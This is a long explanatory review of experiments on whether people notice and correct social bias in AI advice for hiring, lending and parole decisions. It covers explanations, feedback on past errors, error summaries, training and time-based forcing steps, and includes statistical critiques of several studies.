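This matters for social bias because several parts of a system can have the same bias. If a hiring system's ratings for education, abilities and personality were all based on records of whom a company hired in the past, all three might be too low for women. A recruiter who saw three poor ratings would seem to have more reason to reject a woman than one who saw a single poor score, but would have no better evidence about her.

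#### Longer explanations

Language models can easily add depth by writing more about each reason. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) discusses experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, in which 301 people read language models' explanations in different styles, and concludes that people take length as a sign of expertise. It also warns that a detailed, confident explanation may make readers think they understand a subject when they have only read something fluent about it.

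*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, mentioned earlier, suggests something similar, although its experiment varied the wording of explanations and not the amount of detail. It reports that much of the extra agreement produced by explanations came from cases in which the AI was wrong.

Research on explanations in general is no more encouraging. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. But the paper also reports that less experienced users of medical imaging benefited most from more detailed output, and that people relied on an AI more appropriately when they could discuss its opinion on each aspect of a decision.

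### Showing how much sex counted

The clearest evidence that a relevant detail helps comes from an experiment on bias detection. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 818 people the decisions of a loan model that was more likely to approve men. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. Each participant saw seven scenarios, one of which compared a man and a woman who were identical except for their sex. The model approved only one of them.

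The researchers first compared six common kinds of chart. Some printed how much each feature had raised or lowered the chance of approval. Others left people to work this out, for example from a separate graph for each feature showing how the prediction would change if only that feature changed. People understood the model much better when the charts stated the effects directly, scoring an average of 39.0 on the researchers' test, compared with 23.5 for the other charts. People who understood the model better also trusted it less, mainly because they thought it was more biased.

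These charts differed in many ways, so the researchers then changed one thing at a time. When they made the effects explicit in a chart that had left them implicit, people recognised more bias (p < 0.001). The increase was small, at 0.22 standard deviations. A person who saw the explicit version would report more bias than a person who saw the original about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

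Kaufman and colleagues added information about features that were already on the screen, so their explanations became more detailed as well as more relevant. The added information helped because one of the features was sex, and people could see from its printed effect that the model treated men and women differently. In the apartment experiments, the weight for bathrooms was just as explicit, but people had to combine it with a strange floor plan to see the problem.

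Simpler charts, with fewer visual elements, also made people see more bias, even when they understood the model equally well. This fits the idea that clutter can hide a relevant item. But the researchers simplified the design without varying the number of features, so the result doesn't show how many other features it takes to make people overlook the bar representing sex.

The experiment may overstate how readily people would notice the bias in practice. After each scenario, the researchers asked whether the model included "potentially discriminating factors", so participants would know what to look for after the first one. Participants also had no loans to decide on, so the results don't show whether they would correct for the bias. In the earlier lending experiment, the gender bar made people rate the AI as less fair, yet it also led them to accept fewer women.

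Conversely, Kaufman and colleagues also redesigned the chart of a biased model so that people saw less bias in the model, while their understanding stayed high. People trusted the model more (by 0.19 standard deviations), although it had not changed. A company that wanted its system to look fair could therefore give accurate explanations in a design that draws less attention to the applicant's sex.

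## What should people be told about the AI's past errors?

The explanations in the earlier experiments described how an AI works or why it gave an output. An organisation can instead tell people how often the AI has been wrong, and about whom. It can do this by showing people the outcome after each decision, or by giving them a summary of the errors for each group.

Showing people the right answers made them much better at guessing the number of dots in a picture, but the algorithm in that task guessed too low for every picture. A social bias is a difference between groups, so people need to see far more outcomes to notice one.

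### Why single outcomes seldom reveal a social bias

Suppose a bank's AI is wrong about 20% of men and 35% of women, and a loan officer learns that it was wrong about one woman. This is weak evidence, because an unbiased AI also makes mistakes about women. If the officer had thought there was a 10% chance that the AI had this bias, and a 90% chance that it was wrong about 20% of everyone, Bayes' rule would raise the 10% to only 16%:

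(0.10 × 0.35) / (0.10 × 0.35 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.16

To detect the gap reliably, the officer has to compare error rates over many cases. A standard formula gives the number of cases required from each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. If the error rates were 20% and 35%, an officer would need about 135 cases from women and 135 from men. An officer who handles ten applications a day would need 27 working days to collect them and would have to record every outcome by sex. If the error rates were 20% and 25%, the officer would need about 1,090 cases from each group.

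*Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) notes that the evidence in a specific case is often ambiguous. It also separates people's ability to detect discrimination from their tendency to assume it has occurred, which is similar to separating sensitivity from criterion. Seeing a few outcomes can make an officer more suspicious without making them better at telling a biased AI from an unbiased one.

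The arrangement of the evidence also affects whether people notice bias. In *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination* (1994), people looked at the qualifications and salaries of women and men in ten departments of an imaginary company. They easily noticed when the better-qualified sex in a department earned less. They found it harder to notice other discrimination, such as when women were slightly less qualified than men but earned far less. A loan officer who learns outcomes one at a time, in no particular order, has even less help comparing groups.

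### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Many outcomes also take years to become known. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, used data on American loans, about 70% of which ran for three years and the rest for five. By the time a bank knows how such loans turned out, it may have replaced the AI.

Other outcomes never become known. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Green and Chen therefore had to limit their experiments to defendants whom courts had released and loans that the lender had granted.

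Missing outcome data can make an AI look fairest toward the group it harms most. In an invented example, a bank follows an AI that requires stronger evidence of creditworthiness from women than from men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Approved, and repaid | 38 | 60 |
| Approved, but did not repay | 2 | 10 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 32 | 10 |
| Refused, and would not have repaid | 28 | 20 |

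The AI wrongly refuses 32 of the 70 women who would have repaid (46%), and 10 of the 70 men (14%). But the bank sees outcomes only for the people it approved. Among them, 5% of the women and 14% of the men failed to repay, so a loan officer who saw the outcome of every loan would conclude that the AI made fewer mistakes about women. The bank could estimate how often the AI wrongly refuses women and men by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, but it would lose money on many of them.

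### When feedback made people worse

Even immediate and complete feedback can do harm. Green and Chen recruited people online to estimate risks as percentages, in steps of ten. Of these, 1,156 people estimated how likely defendants were to be rearrested or miss their trial after release, and 732 estimated how likely borrowers were to default. Everyone judged 40 real cases and earned a bonus that depended on this score:

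score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it did not. The table shows average scores for the AI alone and for four of the six conditions the researchers compared.

| What participants saw | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| The case only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| The AI's estimate | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| The AI's estimate, after giving their own | 0.782 | 0.813 |
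| The AI's estimate, and the outcome afterwards | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| (AI alone) | 0.803 | 0.823 |

In one of the other two conditions, the AI's estimate was already filled in in the answer box. In the other, it came with a list of the features that had raised or lowered it. Neither clearly improved on showing the estimate alone. Feedback made people's performance significantly worse, and for defendants it eliminated the entire benefit of the AI.

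The reason seems to be that each outcome was a yes or no. Before any feedback, people in this group matched the AI's estimate exactly for 43% of defendants. After the first outcome, this fell to an average of 26%, and people began to predict 0% or 100% more often. Suppose 30% of defendants like the one on the screen break the terms of their release. Predicting 30% scores 0.79 on average, while predicting 0% scores 0.70. But someone who sees "did not reoffend" after predicting 30% may feel that 0% was the right answer.

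People who received feedback also showed the widest racial gap in how they adjusted the AI's estimates. The AI did not use race, but participants saw each defendant's race. With feedback, their predictions averaged 1.3 points above the AI's for Black defendants and 2.8 points below for White defendants, a gap of 4.1 points. The gap was 2.3 points for people who saw the AI's estimate without feedback, and 0.6 points for those who gave their own estimate first.

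People added these biases, so the experiment does not show whether feedback helps people recognise an AI's bias. Still, seeing 40 outcomes did not help participants judge the AI. Those who had seen it do well rated its accuracy no higher than those who had seen it do badly did. This was a demanding test because everyone used the same model, and the accuracy they saw differed only because they had different cases.

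### Ten rounds with a biased adviser

Feedback looks more useful in an experiment where the AI had a large bias and people saw results in batches. In *Human-Machine Collaborative Decision-making in Organizations*, Luong, Kumar and Lang (2021) asked business students to approve or reject 100 real loan applications in ten rounds of ten. In each round, the students decided, saw the AI's predictions and could change their decisions. They then learned how the loans had turned out, how often they and the AI had been right, and what they had earned.

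The researchers randomly labelled half of the applicants "Purple" and half "Orange", to keep the students' own prejudices out of the experiment. For 35 students, the AI was biased against Purple applicants:

| AI's errors | Purple | Orange |
|---|---|---|
| Good loans rejected | 60% | 20% |
| Bad loans approved | 20% | 60% |

For another 28 students, all four error rates were 20%.

The biased AI influenced the students, but they were less biased than it was. They rejected good Purple loans 14 percentage points more often than good Orange ones. That gap was 6 points among students with the unbiased AI and 40 points for the biased AI alone. The gap in wrongly approved loans was 16 points for students with the biased AI, 5 for those with the unbiased AI, and 40 for the biased AI alone.

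The students also seemed to learn. In the last five rounds, those with the biased AI made the imaginary bank an average of $4,546 more per round than the AI would have made alone. Judging from the reported improvement, they had made about $1,600 less than the AI in the first five. Students with the unbiased AI also improved, but still earned less than their AI.

Yet the students did not report the bias. When asked whether the AI had treated all applicants equally, students with the biased AI gave an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 and the others gave 5.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students with the biased AI did trust it about 15% less. By the formula above, about 20 good loans from each group are enough to detect a gap between 60% and 20%. The students saw 25, with the groups in different colours. If people don't name a bias this large after such clear feedback, they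 are unlikely to name the subtler one at the bank.

Luong and colleagues conclude that the students implicitly detected the bias. A simpler possibility is that the students noticed the AI's advice was often wrong. The biased AI was right 60% of the time and the unbiased one 80%, so students who compared only these accuracy rates with their own results had good reason to rely on the biased AI less. Relying on it less would have reduced the gap between Purple and Orange applicants even if nobody looked at the colours.

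It is also uncertain how much the students learned from feedback, because all of them received it. The loans differed between rounds, which changed average profits by up to $39,000 per round, far more than the apparent learning did. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the loans in the later rounds. A better test would give both AIs the same overall accuracy, shuffle the loans between rounds and withhold feedback from half of the students.

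### Telling people where the AI fails

An organisation can tell people how often an AI has been wrong, so that they don't have to count its errors themselves. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested messages about how accurate an AI was for a particular kind of case. They divided 225 online workers between three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. On each task, a third of the workers had no AI, a third had an AI, and a third had the AI and the messages.

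The researchers said the AI was 90% accurate. Each person actually saw it get 19 of 20 ordinary items right, but only two of five in one weak group and one of five in another. The weak groups included reviews with more than three exclamation marks and two similar kinds of woodpecker. The messages appeared only on the ten items from the weak groups.

The messages helped with the woodpeckers. People who had the AI but no messages did worse on these birds than people without an AI, and the messages removed that harm. People could already tell the birds apart, so once they knew not to trust the AI, they could use their own judgement.

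The messages made no clear difference to how people judged the fake reviews in the weak groups. A review is either real or fake, so someone who reads that the AI is right about only 20% of such reviews can reverse its answer and be right 80% of the time. People apparently did not think of this, or did not trust the figure enough to act on it.

In the fake-review and bird tasks, people who saw the messages were significantly more accurate overall than people without an AI, but not significantly more accurate than people with the AI alone. Part of the apparent gain came from ordinary items, where people who saw the messages seemed to follow the AI more. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people see an AI as more reliable when its errors are confined to known groups.

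That could be a problem with social bias. If a company tells recruiters that its system underrates women, and says nothing about age because nobody has checked, recruiters may trust the system more when it rejects older men.

Cabrera and colleagues recommend that messages about an AI's past errors be simple, focus on common or serious errors, and help people decide whether to override the AI and what to do instead. The last requirement is the hardest to meet for a social bias. Suppose recruiters learn that a system is wrong about 35% of women. If they reversed every recommendation about women, they would be wrong about 65%. Knowing that nearly all the errors are rejections of qualified women would help more, because recruiters could then recheck only the women the system rejects. They would still need other evidence to tell which of those women were qualified.

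Warning people about an AI's faults can be useful even when developers could try to fix them. Cabrera and colleagues argue that repairs can require expensive new data and can introduce new failures, so people may have to work with a known fault for some time.

#### Wording the summary

People can also misread a correct summary. *A Framing Effect in the Judgment of Discrimination* (Hsee and Li, 2022) found that judgements of discrimination depend on whether people see how many were accepted or how many were rejected. People expect the groups they are shown to be equal in size and overlook what they could infer about the people they aren't shown.

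Suppose 40 men and 20 women apply for a loan, and a bank approves half of each. Reporting that it approved 20 men and 10 women makes the bank look biased against women, while reporting that it refused 20 men and 10 women makes it look biased against men. Hsee and Li found this effect in American, Asian and European samples, whether or not the decision-maker really discriminated. A summary that gives rates, such as "approved 50% of men and 50% of women", should be harder to misread than one that gives only counts.

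### Teaching people before they use the AI

People have to divide their attention between on-screen messages and the case, so some researchers teach them about an AI's failures beforehand. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 attempt by Hussein Mozannar and colleagues. After the lesson, people became more accurate at classifying images with an AI's help, but not at answering exam questions with a language model's help.

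Stringham and colleagues thought accuracy might be the wrong measure, because a person may know that the model will probably get a statistics question wrong but use its answer anyway if they can't solve it themselves. So they asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, only whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. The participants then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

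The improvement was uneven, as these examples show.

| Subject | Failures predicted correctly before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Participants seem to have applied some descriptions to questions that did not really fit them. Recruiters who learn that a system underrates women would not have this difficulty if they could see each applicant's sex, but they might if they had to recognise a looser category such as "people with unconventional careers".

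No group judged the questions twice without the lesson, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The results also concern GPT-3.5, which is now very old. But the measure usefully separates knowing where an AI fails from being able to do better.

Stringham and colleagues also propose two numbers for choosing which failures to teach:

coverage = the AI's errors in the group / all of its errors

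error ratio = the AI's errors in the group / its correct answers in the group

They consider an error ratio of at least 0.5, or one wrong answer for every two right ones, high enough to teach, but stress that the threshold should depend on the stakes. A training course that uses these measures might still leave out a social bias. Suppose an AI is wrong about 35% of a minority that makes up a tenth of applicants, and about 20% of everyone else. The minority's error ratio is 0.54, which just passes. But the minority accounts for only 16% of the AI's errors (its coverage), so a trainer who wanted to prevent as many errors as possible might choose another topic, even though this one matters most for fairness.

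*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared reading about an AI with practising alongside it, in a study where 60 participants worked with an AI on a fast-paced surveillance task. Those who practised inferred much of what the documentation contained and were more willing to experiment, but felt they understood the AI's internal processes less well. The researchers recommend combining documentation, structured training and free exploration. Practice is less likely to reveal a social bias, though, because a trainee would need hundreds of practice cases to see the gap at the bank.

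### Charts of bias in parole decisions

Unlike these experiments, Daish and colleagues' parole experiment put a summary of social bias on the screen while participants made realistic decisions about people. The 48 American participants, half of them Black and half White, decided whether to grant parole to people convicted of crimes. The profiles came from real court records, but the researchers gave the same criminal histories to Black and White candidates and to men and women, so race and sex did not predict who would reoffend.

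Everyone worked under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. A red line on the chart showed the size and direction of the bias, horizontal bars showed how much each feature contributed, and a pop-up note described the practical effect.

The bias on the chart was a difference in how often the AI was right when it recommended denying parole:

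bias = [TP / (TP + FP)] for the majority − [TP / (TP + FP)] for the minority

TP is the number of candidates the AI would deny parole who would have reoffended, and FP is the number it would deny parole who would not have reoffended. If the AI recommended denying parole to 50 White and 50 Black candidates, and 35 of the White and 25 of the Black candidates would have reoffended, the bias would be 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. A developer can find a feature's contribution by shuffling its values among the candidates and recalculating the bias. If shuffling previous offences reduced the bias to 0.05, previous offences would have contributed 0.15.

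Daish and colleagues measured fairness by each participant's accuracy gap. Someone who made the right decision for 75% of Black candidates and 50% of White ones had a gap of 25 points, as did someone with the reverse figures. The average racial gap was 26.6 points when people worked alone, 16.7 with the AI, and 11.1 with the AI and the chart. The gender gap fell from 24.5 to 17.2 and then 11.0. Most of the other fairness measures also improved significantly. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts led people to decide more fairly.

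#### Could chance explain the result?

There was no real bias for participants to find. The researchers produced the charts with a random number generator and balanced the recommendations so that the AI was right half the time for every group. Reading a chart correctly therefore could not help anyone make a better decision.

The conditions also differed in length. People made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, so each racial group had 4, 8 and 16 cases respectively. Small samples can produce large gaps by luck. Someone who judges both groups equally well could still be right about three of four Black candidates and two of four White ones, a 25-point gap.

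Participants were right about 60% of the time in every condition. If they had no bias and a 60% chance of being right about each candidate, the binomial distribution would give their average gap.

| | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per group | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Average gap from chance alone | 26.7 | 19.2 | 13.7 |
| Reported gap, race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Reported gap, sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |

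Chance alone produces nearly the whole pattern. The reported gaps with the AI are slightly smaller than the calculation predicts, perhaps because some cases were easier than others, which makes luck matter less. With 48 unbiased participants, the expected fall from 26.7 to 13.7 points would be almost four times its standard error, so it would usually be statistically significant.

Daish and colleagues considered this problem. They say they ran a simulation with artificial data before the experiment and found that the variability from the different numbers of questions was "non-significant". They do not describe the simulation in enough detail to show why its result differs from this calculation.

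The gap between men and women supports the chance explanation because it shrank about as much as the racial gap, even though the charts covered only ethnic bias and nobody had mentioned sex. Daish and colleagues found it unclear why people became fairer, but longer conditions would produce smaller gaps in both race and sex.

They also report that decisions to deny parole became more accurate. When participants worked alone, an average of 45% of the people they denied parole were reoffenders, compared with 63% when they had the chart. But half of all candidates were reoffenders and about 60% of decisions were right, so at least 55% of those denied parole were reoffenders when pooled across all participants. The average is probably lower because some participants denied parole to very few people, so their individual percentages could easily be zero, which is more likely in 8 decisions than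 in 32.

Some participants may still have used the charts. They identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, so many knew roughly what the charts showed. But they agreed with the AI about as often with the charts (57%) as without them (59%), and they found the system harder to use with the charts.

Daish and colleagues could test the chance explanation with their existing data by drawing eight balanced decisions per person from each condition and recalculating the gaps. If the gaps were still smaller with the charts, the result would be worth following up with a new experiment. That experiment could use equally long conditions and an AI that really was biased, so that people who understood the chart would have a bias to correct.

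## Does time to think, or a reason to think, help?

The aids discussed so far gave people more information about an AI, but people also need time to use it and a reason to make the effort. An organisation could slow decisions down, or pay people to look for bias. Most experiments on slowing people down used AIs that made occasional errors. Only the research on motives includes experiments with AIs biased against a group.

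### How advice becomes an anchor

An AI's advice can act as an anchor, as people's own guesses may have done in the apartment-price experiments. In an account that goes back to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974, people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach an answer that seems plausible. Adjusting takes effort, so they usually stop too soon. If an AI suggests a salary of £30,000 for a woman whose experience is worth £40,000, a recruiter might go up to £34,000, find that reasonable and stop. If the AI's suggestions are this low for every woman, the recruiter's offers to women will all be too low.

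*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) treats an AI's recommendation as an anchor and argues that people in a hurry stop adjusting away from it even earlier. Extra time should therefore help.

Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe anchoring with a modified version of Bayes' rule. Applied to whether a borrower will repay, it looks like this:

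odds of repaying = (evidence from the application)^α × (evidence from the AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ

Each piece of evidence is expressed as its probability if the borrower will repay, divided by its probability if the borrower won't. All three exponents are 1 in a rational decision, but β is greater than 1 in an anchored one, which gives the AI's advice too much weight.

Suppose the prior odds are even and the application favours repayment by 3 to 1. The AI predicts default, which it does half as often for people who repay as for people who don't, so its prediction multiplies the odds of repayment by 0.5. The odds are then 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, a 60% chance of repayment, and a rational loan officer disagrees with the AI. If β is 2, the multiplier is 0.25, so the odds are 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, a 43% chance of repayment, and the officer follows the AI.

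Time to think might bring β back to 1, but the officer still wouldn't know that the AI is biased. Suppose the AI wrongly predicts default for women so often that, when it predicts default for a woman, the officer should multiply her odds of repayment by 0.75. If her application favours repayment by 1.6 to 1, the correct odds are 1.6 × 0.75 = 1.2, and she should get the loan. An officer who multiplies by 0.5 for everyone gets 0.8 and refuses her, even without anchoring.

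### Three ways to slow a decision down

| Method | When the extra time comes | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slower AI | Before the advice appears | People may do something else while they wait |
| More time per case | While the advice is on the screen | The advice has already become an anchor |
| Answering first | Before the advice appears, and people must use it to decide | People may become attached to their own answer |

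Delaying the AI's advice gives people time to form an opinion before the AI can influence it, but requiring them to answer first ensures that they do. People who get extra time only after the advice appears have to undo an influence that has already begun.

### A slower algorithm

*A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) varied how quickly an algorithm gave its advice on simple visual recognition tasks. The studies ran online and in person, and different people saw the fast and slow versions. When the algorithm was slower, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones "somewhat less".

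This pattern is promising because a general change in trust can't explain it. If waiting had only made people more trusting, they would also have followed the bad algorithms more. In signal detection terms, the delay seems to have improved people's sensitivity, not just shifted their criterion.

In interviews, participants from the in-person studies said they had often used the wait to think about how they had reached their own estimates and how the algorithm might have reached its, and to compare the two. People may have needed similar reflection to use the dot experiment's explanation, which took a few rounds to affect their guesses. Park and colleagues had more serious decisions in mind, such as parole, but people can't judge whether a prisoner will reoffend by looking at a picture for a few more seconds.

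Other research found that a delay makes people trust an algorithm's predictions less. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans ran seven studies with 1,928 people for *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (2020). In the first two, participants imagined predicting students' success or a company's sales with help from a colleague or an algorithm. Some predictions came "immediately" and others "after a long pause". Participants judged slow predictions from colleagues to be more accurate than fast ones, but slow predictions from algorithms to be less accurate. The effects for algorithms were very small (0.11 and 0.14, where researchers conventionally call 0.2 small). In a later study with money at stake, people were also more willing to rely on an algorithm's sports predictions when they came quickly.

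Efendić and colleagues explain this by how hard people think the task is. A slow answer suggests effort, whether it comes from a person or an algorithm. People see effort as a good sign in a human, because they think prediction is hard for humans, but not in an algorithm, because they think the task should be easy for it.

The two sets of results can both be right. In Efendić's first two studies, participants read that the algorithm had been slow but did not have to wait for it, so they got no extra time to think. Park's participants did have to wait, and the extra time may have mattered more than what the delay suggested about the algorithm.

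Newer studies have mostly measured how waiting affects people's opinion of an AI. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan and colleagues (2026) had people do office tasks with a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start answering. According to Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better*, the 240 participants prompted the chatbot and copied its text about equally often at every speed, but those who waited only 2 seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful. Ratings were no better after 20 seconds than after 9, and the longer wait frustrated some people.

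This is the opposite of what happened with predictions, but it fits the same explanation if people think giving advice or drafting text is hard for a machine. It also shows a danger of slowing an AI down. A company could add a pause that makes a biased system seem more careful, and people might trust it more without checking it any better.

The effect may not hold up in everyday use. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed 324,029 conversations from a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Answers slowed by heavy traffic were no more likely to win the vote, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points from doubling the wait. But doubling the wait for the first answers made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask another question, which is one way to check an answer.

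Chen and colleagues also found that visitors' judgements of quality depended on how the text appeared. The website showed some answers gradually, as the model wrote them, and sometimes showed a stored answer all at once. The same texts won 57% of decisive votes when they appeared gradually. When they appeared all at once, they won 29%, and visitors called them incorrect more often. People's ratings of an AI are therefore poor evidence of whether a delay helped them judge it. Of these studies, only Park's compared how people used good and bad advice.

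### More time with the advice on the screen

Rastogi and colleagues tested whether extra time helps. In their first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. They practised on 15 students, learning the right answer each time, and read that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction on the screen. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and could not move on early.

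For eight of the students, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction, choosing cases where participants probably knew enough to notice. Participants disagreed with these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. The trend was statistically significant, but the true effect of the extra 15 seconds could be anything from about 2 to 27 percentage points. For the other 28 students, participants disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had. Extra time seems to have helped only when people already knew enough to catch the error.

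To avoid slowing down every decision, Rastogi and colleagues next tried giving people more time only when the AI was unsure. The second experiment had 479 participants, who saw three facts about each student that the AI did not use. The table shows how accurate they were overall and in the cases where the AI was both wrong and unsure.

| Group | Time per case | All cases | AI wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
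| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, equal time | About 18 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, time varied at random | 10 or 25 seconds | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 10 or 25 seconds | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with a label showing the AI's confidence | 10 or 25 seconds | 61.9% | 43.8% |

No way of dividing up the time clearly improved overall accuracy. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, seeing its advice lowered people's accuracy by about 25 points. Giving them 25 seconds for these cases made almost no difference by itself. Adding the label recovered about 6 points, but no group saw the label without the change in timing, so the label alone may explain the gain.

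The shorter times may also have backfired. People who got only 10 seconds when the AI was confident agreed with it in 84% of those cases, compared with about 88% in the groups whose timing did not depend on its confidence. The researchers suggest that the pattern of long and short times made the AI seem worse than it was.

This method would be risky with a biased AI, which may be most confident about the people it treats unfairly. The hospital models always gave patients over 80 a high likelihood of pneumonia, so this method would have given doctors the least time to consider those patients.

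### Steps that force people to think

A cognitive forcing function is a step designed to interrupt quick, automatic decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies the idea to AI-assisted writing and traces it to medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", in which doctors pause to reconsider a diagnosis.

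Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 online workers. For each photo of a meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with explanations. In a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

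Some participants saw the AI's advice immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, answer the question themselves first, or wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace, and how often they followed the AI's wrong choice.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with a forcing step |
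|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps more than tripled people's success when the AI was wrong, though people without an AI still did much better on those questions. But overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was right three quarters of the time, so these figures imply that people's success when it was right fell from about 72% to 67%. The steps seem to have made people reject some good advice along with the bad. That loss might be acceptable where the AI's errors do serious harm.

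Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three steps, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting or clicking a button. People also found the system more complex with a forcing step. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An employer who chose the design its staff preferred might therefore choose one that makes them miss more errors.

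#### Who benefited

The researchers also divided participants by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard. They concluded that the forcing steps mainly helped people who scored high, and warned that such steps could widen the gap between the two groups.

The evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, the steps raised the share of people who picked the right ingredient to replace from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. Both increases were significant and similar in size. The groups differed more on the complete task, which also required choosing the best replacement. Success rose from 2% to 11% in the high group. In the low group it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. The steps may have helped both groups notice the AI's mistake, but mainly helped the high group find a better answer.

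#### Becoming attached to the first answer

Answering first also has a drawback, because people can anchor on their own answers. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment on predicting which students would drop out, the longer people had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to change it when the AI disagreed. They may have had strong reasons for their answer, or they may have grown attached to it. When the AI was right and participants were wrong, they switched only 48% of the time.

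If a recruiter is prejudiced and the AI is fair, answering before seeing the AI's answer could preserve the prejudice. Still, Spillner and colleagues point to Green and Chen's finding that people performed better with an AI when they answered first.

An AI can also tell people when to think without telling them what to decide. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes an experiment in which chess players got either a recommended move or a prompt to slow down and think. The recommended moves helped more immediately, but players who got the prompts also played better in the moves that followed. An AI that only prompts people gives them no answer to anchor on, but it could still be biased in what it prompts them to check, for example by rarely suggesting a second look at women they rejected.

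### When people read the explanation

Extra time helps only if people spend it on something useful. In the dropout experiment, people often spent under five seconds on the AI's advice and explanation, and most of those tested missed an instruction hidden in the explanation. Spillner and colleagues analysed what made people look for longer.

Disagreement with the AI had the clearest influence on how long people spent deciding. When the AI agreed with their first answer, they spent only about half as long on the second decision. This helps explain why so many people missed the hidden instruction, which the researchers had put in the easiest case, where everyone already agreed with the AI.

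People will read explanations most carefully when their own judgement already differs from the AI's, which makes it harder for them to recognise a bias they share. A recruiter who shares the AI's bias against mothers will agree when it rejects them, and so will have little reason to read its explanation.

The format of the explanation also affected how long people took. Compared with no explanation, they took 1.9 times as long with highlighting, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text, although all three contained the same information. Some of the extra time was probably spent just reading. People who saw the bar chart or text were more likely to switch to the AI's answer.

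Spending longer on an explanation did not reliably help people judge it. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read text explanations switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. People with AI experience were better at telling the two apart, switching 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. These comparisons are exploratory and the researchers did not test them separately, but they suggest that spending longer reading an AI's argument may mostly make novices more likely to be persuaded by it.

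### Occasional errors and systematic bias

None of these experiments on time and forcing steps tested whether people could recognise a social bias. Park and colleagues compared good and bad algorithms. Rastogi and colleagues reversed a few correct predictions, Buçinca and colleagues made their AI misread some photos, and the AI in the dropout experiment was wrong in 4 of 15 cases. The researchers did not tie these errors to any particular group of people.

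In the meal experiment, people could catch an error by thinking harder about one case, such as by noticing that the AI's list left out the pasta on the plate. But a biased rejection of one woman may contain no error that obvious, however long a recruiter spends on her application.

Forcing steps might still reduce the harm. A recruiter who decides before seeing the AI's advice is likely to give it less weight, so less of the AI's bias will reach the final decision. The recruiter would then be correcting for the bias without detecting it, as in the hiring experiment with German and Turkish applicants.

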